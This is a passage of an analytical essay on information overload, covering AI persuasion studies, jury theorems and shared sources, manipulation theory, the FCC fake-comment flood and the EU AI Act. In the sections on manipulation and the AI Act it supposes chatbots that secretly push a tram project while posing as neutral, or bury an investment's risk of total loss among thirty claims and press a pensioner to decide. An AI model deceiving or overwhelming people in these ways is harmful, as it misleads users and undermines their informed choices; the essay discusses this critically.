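The speed of the decline is also evidence about how the claims persuaded people. In Chaiken's experiments, opinion changes tended to last longer when they came from arguments than when they came from liking the speaker. If the AI had persuaded people mainly because its long replies looked impressive, its effect should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders. Instead, the AI kept 14% of its original effect, compared with 5% for the humans. But the AI's remaining effect could be anything from 0.4 to 3.3 points,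 or about 3% to 26% of the original, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that the number of claims served as a cue.

An effect that fades in months can still influence a vote or purchase made the same day. In the last of the 2026 experiments, listeners could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave an average of 14.7 pence more than those who had talked to professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

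Researchers also paid the participants in all these experiments. A person who gets six long replies from a campaign's chatbot at home will often close the window. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues warned that people may be least willing to have the long, detailed conversations that persuade them best. Their participants could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but stayed for an average of seven. That suggests some interest in the conversation, though people who sign up for surveys have already set time aside.

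However, a persuader may not need a whole conversation. In the 2025 experiments, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a single 200-word message, so the message had about two thirds of the effect or slightly more. In the 2026 experiments, an unlimited AI made nearly six claims in an average reply, more than a coached debater made in a whole conversation. So someone who reads only one reply still sees several claims, which she probably won't check.

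## What overload does to collective decisions

A false claim that misleads one reader may do no harm if a group makes the decision. Voters, jurors and committee members make mistakes, but if their mistakes are unrelated, the majority can still be right. The effect of overload on a group therefore depends on both how many mistakes its members make and whether they make the same ones.

### When mistakes cancel out

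In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. His theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out, concerns a group that votes on two options, one of them correct. Each of the *n* members has the same chance *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half. The members' mistakes are also independent, so knowing that one member is wrong gives no clue about the others. If *n* is odd, the chance that the majority is right is

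*P* = Σₖ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The sum runs over every *k* greater than *n*/2, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. As the group grows, *P* rises towards 1.

If 101 people vote and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such people, it is right 99.9% of the time. The votes behave like tosses of a coin slightly weighted toward heads. The more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most of them land heads.

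Overload may hardly affect such a group if it only makes people a little less accurate. The six-second deadline in Sultan and colleagues' experiment reduced accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%. If 101 of those participants had voted on a headline and made independent mistakes, the majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time with or without the deadline.

A small loss of accuracy matters more when voters are barely better than chance. If their accuracy falls from 55% to 52%, a group of 101 is right only 66% of the time. A larger group can make up for mistakes of this kind, and one of 1,001 is still right about 90% of the time.

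### When people follow the same source

Now suppose that 10 of the 101 voters stop judging for themselves and follow a single source, which is wrong. The correct option then needs 51 votes from the other 91, and the chance of getting them is about 46%. If 30 people follow the source, the correct option needs 51 votes out of 71, and the chance falls to about 0.3%.

More voters make this problem worse. The table shows how often the majority is right when each independent voter has a 55% chance of being right.

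| Voters | All independent | About 10% follow a source that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 84% | 46% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 37% |
| 10,001 | almost 100% | 14% |

In a very large group, the followers' wrong votes make up 10% of the total. The independent voters, who are wrong 45% of the time, add another 40.5%. The wrong option therefore gets 50.5% of the vote, a narrow but almost certain majority.

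Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, model a group in which each member uses either a cue that everyone sees in the same form or one that each member samples independently. If the independent cue is right with probability *r*, a large group can be sure of the right answer only if more than 1/(2*r*) of its members use that cue. Below that threshold, a very large group is right exactly as often as the shared cue is. For *r* = 0.55 the threshold is about 91%, so the shared cue determines the decision if slightly more than 9% of the group uses it. For *r* = 0.7, about 29% of the group would have to use the shared cue for this to happen.

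The shared source can make the group less accurate even if it is more accurate than its followers. Suppose that 30 of the 101 voters follow a source that is right 80% of the time. Each of them becomes more accurate, and the average accuracy of all 101 rises from 55% to 62%. But the group is now right only about 80% of the time, down from 84%, because the independent voters can no longer outvote the source when it is wrong. Anyone who controls the source can also decide the vote without persuading a majority.

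Kao and Couzin, who study animal groups, found that small groups often do best when their members get some of their information from the same source. Chance affects a small group's decision more, so the group sometimes decides correctly despite a misleading shared cue, as the 101 voters in the table do more often than the 10,001. They point out that people also get information from common sources, such as news networks and influential individuals.

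A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their votes will still be correlated if they have seen the same evidence or learned the same way of thinking about it. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore replaced Condorcet's theorem with one in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. Their result differs from Kao and Couzin's because the two rest on different assumptions about how often the evidence misleads people.

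For example, each voter might have a 95% chance of getting an easy question right and a 45% chance of getting a slightly misleading one right. If the two kinds are equally common, one voter alone is right 70% of the time. A huge group gets every easy question right and every misleading one wrong, so it is right only 50% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann rule this out by assuming that questions on which people have a 45% chance are no more common than those on which they have a 55% chance, and likewise for every other distance from one half. That may be reasonable when nobody is interfering, but a manipulator can make one question misleading without making any other question easier.

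In simulations reported in *The wisdom of stalemates*, groups that exchanged opinions until they agreed were more accurate than groups that counted initial votes, especially when some of the information was shared. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* examines splitting a group into smaller ones, which can limit the influence of a shared cue. Discussion and splitting the group both take time, and an overloaded committee may go straight to a vote.

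### How overload creates shared sources

A shortage of attention is dangerous for a group when its members all use the same shortcut, such as reading the top search result or the most popular post. The ten neighbours who each read 20 random documents about the incinerator missed different things, so together they were fairly likely to find the fact that mattered.

Scientific American's *Information Overload Helps Fake News Spread, and Social Media Knows It* describes a 2006 experiment on popularity by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, with 14,000 online volunteers. Volunteers who could see which songs others in their group were downloading ended up downloading similar songs. Different groups soon favoured different songs, while the choices of volunteers who could not see downloads stayed relatively stable. If popularity simply reflected quality, the groups should have converged on the same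 songs.

Chatbots may become another shared source. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, describes AI as a new kind of social influence because many people consult the same source privately. If the members of a committee have all asked the same chatbot, they may agree because of its answer but think they reached their conclusions independently.

Asking several chatbots protects against error less than it seems to. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often outvoted the correct answer.

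Even a modest correlation limits what a large group can add. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent voters whose combined vote would vary as much as that of *n* correlated ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

Here γ is the correlation between any two voters. If γ is 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten independent ones, and adding another thousand makes almost no difference.

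### Shorter periods of attention

A group also has to keep its attention on a subject long enough to decide about it. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly popular topics replace each other. They identified the 50 most-used hashtags in every hour from 43 billion tweets. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016.

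Topics were still about as popular at their peak, but they rose and fell faster. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found similar changes over longer periods in phrases from books, cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit comments. They found almost no such change in visits to Wikipedia articles or citations of scientific papers, and suggest that popularity matters less in systems people use for knowledge.

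Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain why popular topics came to rise and fall faster without reaching higher peaks, using a model in which topics compete for limited attention. In the model, people imitate each other, so a new topic grows quickly, but they become bored as they consume more about it, and newer topics take over. When the researchers increased how fast people produced and consumed content, the simulated topics changed in the same way as the real ones. The number of tweets per week containing top hashtags did roughly double between late 2013 and the end of 2016. The model's close fit to the data makes the explanation plausible, but changes in how Twitter promoted popular topics could also have contributed.

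Faster turnover could help someone who wants to outlast a scandal. If a journalist needs 15 hours to check an accusation, the average hashtag of 2013 would still have been popular when the article came out, while the average hashtag of 2016 would have stopped being popular three hours earlier. This assumes that a hashtag's hours of popularity are consecutive. The study measured only what large numbers of people were discussing, not any individual's attention span or whether voters or governments made worse decisions as a result.

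### A retracted model of low-quality information

A well-known simulation seemed to show that overload lets bad information spread as easily as good information. Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues (2017), in *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information*, modelled a social network of 1,000 agents averaging 20 connections each. At each step, one agent either posted a new item or reshared something from its feed, which held only the most recent items. Every item had a quality between 0 and 1, and agents were more likely to share better ones. Given one item of quality 0.9 and two of quality 0.3, for example, an agent would share the best one 60% of the time.

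When others posted many new items, a good one could disappear from the agents' feeds before anyone reshared it. Quality therefore had less influence on popularity when agents posted more or looked at fewer items, even though they never became worse at recognising quality.

Qiu and colleagues then used real data to set how much users in the model posted and how much attention they had. On average, about 75% of a Twitter user's posts were original, and people using Tumblr on their phones stopped at about 14 posts per session. When the model also included the differences between users, the correlation between an item's quality and its popularity was about 0.17, where 1 is a perfect match. Ignoring ties, the better of two randomly chosen items would be more popular a little under 59% of the time.

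Their most striking claim was that low-quality items were as likely to go viral as high-quality ones. This seemed to match data on Facebook shares of articles about rumours. But they later found mistakes in their analysis and asked the journal to retract the paper, as BuzzFeed News' *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted* reports. According to *Widely cited study of fake news retracted by researchers* (2019), the journal took almost a year to decide, and retracted the paper in January 2019.

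In an editor's note on its news report about the study (Akpan (2017), in *Study retracted*), PBS attributed the retraction to a software bug and a discrepancy in the modelling. According to the note, the link between overload and sharing low-quality information still holds, but limited attention alone can't explain why misinformation goes viral. Filippo Menczer, who led the research, called it "one of many factors".

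The corrected model still supports a weaker claim, that overload can make a network worse at selecting good information even when everyone prefers it. This result comes from simulated agents, since the Facebook data did not compare busy users with less busy ones. The Scientific American article, which Menczer co-wrote after the paper was retracted, describes the model's results without mentioning the retraction.

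### One liar among fifty agents

*Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when someone deliberately exploits limited attention. In the simulation, 50 agents gossip about how honest each of them is. One agent, the deceiver, always lies and tries to convince everyone that it is honest. The other 49 range from almost completely dishonest to completely honest.

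In each round, every agent starts one conversation, with one partner or several listeners. Ordinary agents prefer to talk to, and about, agents they already know. A listener judges a message by the speaker's reputation and how surprising the message is. Lying agents also give themselves away 10% of the time, as a person might by blushing.

The deceiver praises itself to groups of well-regarded agents. In private it flatters dishonest agents, which gives them a reason to praise it in return. When it speaks to a group, it addresses five or six listeners on average, compared with about three for an ordinary agent.

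Kainz and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 300 rounds for each combination of conditions. They compared agents who talked about familiar subjects with agents who picked subjects at random. The deceiver's reputation is the average share of its statements that other agents think are honest. It starts at 0.5, when nobody knows anything, and an accurate value would be 0.

| Network | Deceiver's reputation with familiar subjects | With random subjects |
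|---|---|---|
| Small-world (close groups with some links between them) | Commonly above 0.6, often above 0.95 | About 0.1 |
| Dense (agents talk to anyone) | Usually 0.5 to 0.95 | About 0.1 |
| Ring (agents mostly talk to one or two others) | Sometimes near 1, often below 0.2 | Around 0.2 |

When agents talked about familiar subjects, the more they heard about the deceiver, the more they talked about it, and small groups kept confirming each other's good opinion of it. When subjects were random, the deceiver could still be at the centre of the network, but agents learned more about everyone else and could work out whose reports about the deceiver to trust.

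Choosing subjects at random helped even when only some agents did it. In small-world networks, the deceiver's average reputation fell when a quarter of the ordinary agents chose this way. Those agents judged the deceiver most accurately, but the others' judgments improved too.

Kainz and colleagues conclude that people should spread their attention over more topics, but the "topics" in their model are the agents themselves, so every conversation provides evidence about who is honest. A person who reads about football and gardening as well as politics doesn't learn which political commentators are reliable. The closest real equivalent is probably comparing the track records of many sources, which takes more effort than reading about more subjects.

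The model also assumes that agents want to know the truth, update their beliefs rationally and have no political loyalties. It contains only one deceiver and no newspapers or other institutions. Kainz and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe the results as possible mechanisms, not predictions about real societies. The simulation limits whom agents talk to and what they talk about, but doesn't vary how much they have to read. It shows how concentrated attention can give one liar a lot of influence, but not that more information causes that concentration.

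### Institutions with too much to read

Public bodies often invite anyone to send them information, so people can overload them on purpose. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million.

Nearly 18 million of these comments were fake, according to the New York Attorney General's report *Fake Comments* (2021). A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, many in the names of real people who had not consented. Another 9.3 million opposed repeal under invented names, and one college student submitted most of those with automated software.

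The fake comments on the two sides would nearly have cancelled out in a vote, but the consultation was supposed to gather facts and arguments, so one good argument could have mattered more than a million copies of a bad one. Reading all 22 million comments at 30 seconds each would take one official about 92 years of full-time work. Software can group identical comments, but somebody still has to decide which of the rest deserve attention.

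The flood of comments made the real ones harder to find and gave officials a reason to doubt any claim about what the public wanted. It probably did not determine the outcome, since the commission's leadership had proposed repeal before the comments arrived.

Institutions can also become overloaded without an attacker. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before formal review, explained why it had limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". The managers of arXiv called the limit a stopgap response to AI.

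Submissions to the preprint server still rose to 42,152 in October despite the author cap, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap limits how many papers each person can submit, but not the total, and about 21,000 people submitting two papers each would be enough to reach October's figure. The cap may have prevented a larger increase.

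STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, went further for its 2027 edition. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors can submit at most five papers and must provide a video of one of them explaining the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. The two previous editions each received about 800 papers, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November.

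The video shifts some of the burden that Simon saw falling on readers back to authors, because explaining a proof takes time even if a model wrote it in minutes. But if reviewers have no more time than before, each paper will get about half as much of it. Reviewers may then rely more on shortcuts, including the reputations of authors whose names they can see. If many reviewers favour the same well-known names, their mistakes will no longer be independent, and an extra review will do less to correct them.

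### Who sees false content

All the calculations about a misleading source depend on how many people follow it. Studies of social media suggest that most users see very little of the most obviously false material. The Russian posts that Eady and colleagues tracked before the 2016 election went mostly to 1% of users. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2019), Grinberg and colleagues found a similar pattern for false news in general. Among more than 16,000 registered voters, 1% accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources, and 0.1% accounted for nearly 80% of the sharing.

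Such concentration protects a majority vote. If only one of the 101 voters follows a wrong source, the group is still right about 82% of the time, compared with 84% when everyone is independent. In a larger group the effect would be even smaller, because 99% of the voters would still be independent, well above Kao and Couzin's threshold of 91%.

A small minority can still do serious harm where no majority is needed. The customers who withdrew money from Metro Bank and the people who rioted after the Southport attack did not have to persuade the others. A close election is also easier to tip, but the people who see the most false news tend to be strongly partisan and may already have decided how to vote.

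Counting only obvious falsehoods also leaves out misleading material that reaches far more people. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), Allen, Watts and Rand combined experiments on persuasion with data on how many people saw each story in early 2021. They estimated that unflagged stories that raised doubts about COVID-19 vaccines reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did. Flagged stories were more persuasive per view, but few people saw them. One of the most viewed unflagged stories was a *Chicago Tribune* report about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. It was factually accurate, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily conclude that the vaccine had killed him.

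## Whether exploiting overload violates autonomy

It is hard to say whether anyone has manipulated a reader who draws a false conclusion from an accurate report like the *Chicago Tribune*'s, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The disagreement matters a great deal for overload, since people can exploit it without lying. None of these three cases involves a false statement:

- The council adds 360 harmless documents to the 40 about its incinerator, so that residents will miss the two about the fumes.
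- A company tunes a feed to keep people scrolling, with no intention of misleading them.
- A chatbot makes thirty accurate claims in favour of a new tram line, more than its listener has time to check.

### Four accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups. In the first, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. This definition covers very little if taken literally, because even a guilt trip works through the victim's own thinking, but a looser reading covers every non-rational influence, including dressing well for a job interview. Massimo Renzo instead argues that a manipulator deliberately interferes with a person's efforts to respond to the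 reasons she has, so that she does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason.

The second group treats manipulation as trickery. In a version Noggle defended in 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, for example, and attention should go to whatever is most relevant to the choice. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account, but argues that it fails. One difficulty is that a teenager who nags his parents for a phone seems to be manipulating them without tricking anyone.

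The third group covers such cases by treating manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. A doctor might make clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient might take it to avoid upsetting her. Most philosophers who discuss pressure think it explains only some kinds of manipulation.

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. They imagine someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, they are tempting her openly, and she can take that into account. If other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, they are manipulating her, even if the articles are accurate and lead her to a better decision.

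Susser and colleagues say that hidden influence works by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide, and that it is more worrying when it targets a particular person's weaknesses. But the only condition they consider strictly necessary for manipulation is that someone intentionally hides the influence. Hiding its purpose can be enough. Smokers can guess why cigarette packs carry graphic warnings, so the warnings don't manipulate them. The warnings would be manipulative if the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials to introduce them so that people would drink instead of smoking.

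The table applies each account to the three cases, using Renzo's version of the first.

| Is it manipulation? | The council's documents | The feed | The chatbot's thirty claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering with reason | Yes | Not unless the company means to weaken users' judgment | Only if the persuader relies on the number of claims, not their content |
| Trickery | Yes, because the council misdirects residents' attention | No, because nobody is trying to mislead users | Only if the persuader selects claims that give a false overall impression |
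| Pressure | Arguably, because an informed objection now takes much more work | Only if the app nags people to stay | Only if the chatbot wears the listener down |
| Hidden influence | Yes, as long as residents don't know the purpose | Perhaps over how long people stay, but not over what they believe | Yes if the chatbot poses as neutral, no if it is open about its aim |

The accounts agree about the council's case, but they would disagree if a local newspaper revealed what the council is doing, because the influence would no longer be hidden. Susser and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. That is true of the martinis, but a resident who knows that the council has buried something still has 400 documents to read and only a 10% chance of finding either of the two that matter. The council is still interfering with her reasoning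 and making it hard for her to object. Hiddenness therefore seems a better test of attempts to persuade people than of attempts to bury a fact.

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about the tram line, thinking it is a neutral research assistant, but the company behind it has secretly told it to support the project. On the hidden-influence account, thirty accurate claims from this chatbot would manipulate her, but the same claims from a chatbot with a campaign's logo would not. On Renzo's account, the logo matters less than why the claims persuade her. She is responding to a reason if she changes her mind because of what the tram would cost. But if she changes it because she assumes nobody could say so much for a bad idea, she may be right about the tram for the wrong reason. The experiments on claim density haven't settled which usually happens.

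Engagement feeds raise the question of whether a system can manipulate people when nobody intends it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different designs and keeps whichever ones increase a target such as time on the platform. The algorithm could arrive at techniques that would clearly be manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say this is manipulation only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator doesn't care whether a method reveals reasons to the people it affects. This definition fits an engagement feed well, since its designers may not care whether a post informs anyone as long as people keep scrolling. But it may be too broad, because it could also cover a pop star who writes catchy songs without trying to reveal reasons to listeners.

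### Whether a flood of true information reduces agency

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser and colleagues say that online manipulation does deeper harm by threatening people's autonomy than by losing them money. In their view, autonomous people govern themselves by acting on reasons they recognise as their own, though nobody is free of influence.

Anderau, the philosopher who introduced the term "epistemic flooding", argues that a flood of information can reduce this kind of control even if nobody planned it and all of it is true. People rarely check what they read, but when the amount of information is manageable, they are free to look into any claim that seems odd. When far more arrives than they can process, they lose part of that freedom.

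Anderau gives the example of Leila, who scrolls through three social media platforms for half an hour after waking up and half an hour before bed. She isn't interested in the presidential election and isn't trying to find anything out, but several friends share accurate articles about who won, and she ends up with a correct belief about the winner. In a second version, her friends share false stories about COVID-19 vaccines. She mostly sees only the headlines, but gradually comes to believe that she should not be vaccinated.

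Leila behaves the same way in both versions, so whether she forms a true belief depends on what her friends happen to post. Anderau doesn't think she does anything wrong in either version, because she has little control over what she absorbs and good reason to trust her friends. But the example doesn't clearly show that the amount of information reduced her freedom. She could have looked up the election result in a few seconds, but didn't because she wasn't interested. She might have picked up the same belief just as passively without any overload, by overhearing two neighbours talking.

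Anderau considers the objection that the flood of posts is like a cake shop. A customer can't eat every cake, but this doesn't limit her freedom, because she can still choose the one she wants. Similarly, Leila can't check every post, but she can check any particular post as carefully as ever.

Anderau replies that seeing a claim leaves something in the reader's mind, whereas looking at a cake doesn't put any of it in the customer's stomach. Suppose Leila sees 300 posts in her hour of scrolling, and each takes five minutes to check. With another hour, she could check 12 of them, or 4%. The other 288 may still influence her.

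The reply is strongest if the Spinozan theory is right and people believe whatever they understand until they make the effort to reject it. The experiments with distracted readers give that theory only limited support. If the theory is wrong, Anderau's fallback is that unchecked posts may leave weaker traces. These include stored information and what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls "aliefs", automatic associations that can affect behaviour without being beliefs. Leila might feel uneasy about a vaccine, for example, without believing that it is dangerous. Repetition also makes claims seem truer, which suggests that exposure leaves a trace whether or not the Spinozan theory is right.

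These traces are weaker, so they support a weaker conclusion. Someone who notices her unease can still ask whether it is justified. Repetition also doesn't require overload, since ten posts making the same claim could affect Leila even if she saw nothing else that day. Overload increases the number of influences she has no time to examine.

Another reply to the cake-shop objection doesn't depend on any theory of belief. The customer can see the cakes before she chooses, whereas the resident can open any of the council's 400 documents but can't tell which two matter until she has read them. The resident is more like a customer with a nut allergy in a shop with 400 unlabelled cakes. Being free to pick any cake doesn't help that customer find a safe one, so she depends on whoever arranged the display.

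Sarah Buss would probably deny that this customer has lost any autonomy. She argues that people who are manipulated usually still make their own choices, and that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation, since falling in love often involves a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the reply that false information makes people less able to achieve goals they have chosen for themselves, which is plausibly a loss of one kind of autonomy. The same reply works for missing information. If the resident wants to protect her children from toxic fumes, burying the evidence frustrates that aim, even though nobody has made the decision for her.

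### More sources and a choice of whom to trust

Abundance can also make people more autonomous. In 1995 the legal scholar Eugene Volokh predicted that cheap speech would let far more speakers, rich and poor, make their work available to everyone. A reader with a thousand sources can leave any of them, and so depends less on a single editor than a reader in a town with one newspaper. People in mainland China who downloaded VPNs when the government blocked Instagram also gained access to Wikipedia.

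This is a problem for any attempt to measure agency by the share of available information a person can examine carefully. Someone who receives only a short government bulletin each morning could study every line, so by that measure she would have more agency than Leila, even though she would have nothing to compare the bulletin with. Anderau doesn't claim that scarcity is better, and allows that people might reasonably give up some agency for a large amount of useful, accurate information.

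People can also rely on others without losing autonomy. Levy (2022) points out in *In Trust We Trust* that scientists could check only a tiny fraction of the work they rely on, even if they did nothing else. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had more than 5,000 authors, none of whom could have verified all of it. Levy concludes that people in well-functioning networks should trust by default and question a speaker's sincerity only when they become aware of possible deception.

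Levy applies this even to people who have been fooled. In 2020 a neuroscientist announced on Twitter that an anonymous anthropology professor had died of COVID-19, then admitted that she had invented the professor. Some people who had believed the professor was real blamed themselves, but Levy thinks they behaved responsibly, because becoming more suspicious of everyone would have lost them more knowledge than it saved.

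Levy writes about knowledge, but his argument extends naturally to autonomy. A patient can't check his doctor's reasoning, but he still governs himself when he follows her advice, because he chose her and would leave if she proved careless. This makes Leila's trust in her friends look less like a failure of agency. However, Levy's argument assumes that deception is fairly rare, and he accepts that trusting by default would stop being worthwhile if fraud became widespread enough. Someone who fills a network with fake speakers may push it towards that point.

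### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good without their consent. Shielding adults from too much information can look paternalistic, since somebody has to decide how much they can handle and which items they can do without.

Observers can also easily mistake choices they dislike for manipulated ones. When the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described various sales practices as manipulative, Sarah Skwire accused them of "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" than themselves. By her reasoning, someone who reads only football news may just like football rather than be the victim of an algorithm.

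Buzzell (2023), in *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, largely dismisses the worry that most government defences against hostile information campaigns would be objectionably paternalistic. He compares the information environment to the natural environment, which people all depend on and share an interest in protecting. He would rather governments dealt with the causes of disinformation, even if this meant interfering more, than filtered and removed individual items. Anderau also favours an environmental approach, partly because people would have to give up too much by leaving social media when everyone they know is on it.

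The comparison with pollution answers only part of the objection, because people disagree about which posts are harmful, while almost everyone agrees that mercury in a river is bad. The charge of paternalism is weaker when a measure gives people something they are already looking for. The resident wants to know about the fumes, so requiring the council to label its documents would not override her judgment, and she could still read all 400.

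A platform that secretly promoted accurate health advice would be harder to defend. It might improve its users' decisions, but on Susser and colleagues' account it would be manipulating them, like the friends who post articles about calories. The platform could reply that it has to put some content first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a man on a crowded train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

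### Using speech to defeat speech

The First Amendment prevents the US government from restricting speech, but the law professor Tim Wu argues in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2017) that it offers little protection against flooding. Judges developed its modern form in response to the prosecution of dissenters during the First World War. The judges assumed that few people would speak publicly, that listeners had plenty of time, and that the main danger was a government that punished speakers. During the war, the government also ran a propaganda agency with more than 150,000 employees, but the courts did not intervene.

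Flooding doesn't fit these assumptions. The First Amendment doesn't restrict private citizens who flood a discussion with posts, and if the government does the flooding, courts are likely to treat the posts as its own lawful speech. A law against flooding would itself restrict speech, so a court might strike it down.

Wu suggests a few ways around this. Courts could hold officials responsible for funding or organising private groups to flood their critics. They could also extend the "captive audience" idea, which the Supreme Court used to uphold a city's ban on trucks that broadcast loud messages in the street. People at home could not avoid the noise, and Wu asks whether people today are equally unable to avoid what arrives on their phones.

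Wu opposes treating large platforms as if they were the government. In 1996 a marketing company argued that AOL's spam filter violated the First Amendment. If the court had agreed, AOL might have had to deliver the spam. Wu also opposes a "fairness doctrine" for social media, modelled on an old rule that made American broadcasters cover public issues fairly. He thinks it would be too hard to administer and too easy to manipulate, though he believes Congress should be allowed to pass one.

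The legal scholar Geoffrey Stone objected, in a reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the First Amendment is hardly obsolete. In his view, the problems Wu describes have become critical only because the amendment has been so successful at preventing government censorship. Reason's *A Law Professor's Beef With a First Amendment 'Spinning Out of Control'* goes further and calls the arguments in a later essay by Wu "sweeping rationales for censorship".

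These critics have a point, because volume alone doesn't distinguish an attack from legitimate public participation. If a thousand residents each send the council an objection, officials have as much to read as if one company had posed as a thousand residents. A government that could punish people for sending too much could use that power against the residents. A ban on impersonation would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't stop people from flooding a debate under their own names.

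### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The European Commission announced guidance on the Act's prohibitions in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), but the law firm Wiggin notes that the guidance isn't binding.

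According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidance breaks each ban into conditions that must all hold. For this one, the main conditions are:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by making them appreciably less able to reach an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
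- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

National authorities enforce the ban, and eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's annual global turnover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets this ban and the next one, on exploiting vulnerabilities, as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. The second ban covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but doesn't list information overload.

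The first ban doesn't mention the amount of information either, but overload could still meet its conditions. The ban wouldn't cover the council if its staff wrote the extra documents themselves. If the council used a language model to write them, a regulator would have to show that an AI system had used the manipulative technique, not just that officials had used its output. The regulator would also need evidence that residents would otherwise have decided differently, perhaps by objecting in time. The fumes might then count as significant harm.

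The feed's operator could argue that its techniques are not "purposefully" manipulative. Saying that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour would not be enough, because the condition on distortion covers effects as well as aims. The regulator would still have to prove significant harm, which is difficult if the feed changes millions of people's views slightly.

The chatbot that promotes a tram line would almost certainly be legal, since changing someone's mind about public transport is unlikely to cause significant harm. The ban differs greatly here from the account by Susser and colleagues, in which hidden influence can be manipulative even when it benefits the person. A chatbot that sold risky investments would be much more likely to fall under the ban. It could give a pensioner thirty accurate claims, mention the chance of losing everything in the 23rd, and press her to decide before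 she had read that far.

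## What reduces the vulnerability

A ban on manipulative AI is usually enforced only after the pensioner has lost her money. Several things could protect her earlier. She could refuse to discuss investments with a chatbot she didn't choose, or a notice on the screen could warn her that the chatbot is trying to sell her something. A rule could limit the company to five claims. Her own software could read the pitch first and put the chance of losing everything at the top.

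These remedies change what the reader reads, how it looks, how much senders can send, or what a filter selects. Most also use some of her attention, so they can fail by using more than they save.

### Ignoring more and checking sources first

*Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens* defines critical ignoring as "choosing what to ignore and where to invest one's limited attentional capacities". One way to do this is self-nudging, in which people remove temptations from their surroundings, for example by deleting an app. *Citizens Versus the Internet* (Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig, 2020) recommends self-nudging against designs that exploit habits, because nobody could detect and resist every attempt at influence. Nieman Lab's *What's the best way to deal with a flood of misinformation?* (2022) points out that ignoring poor material also leaves time to check the rest.

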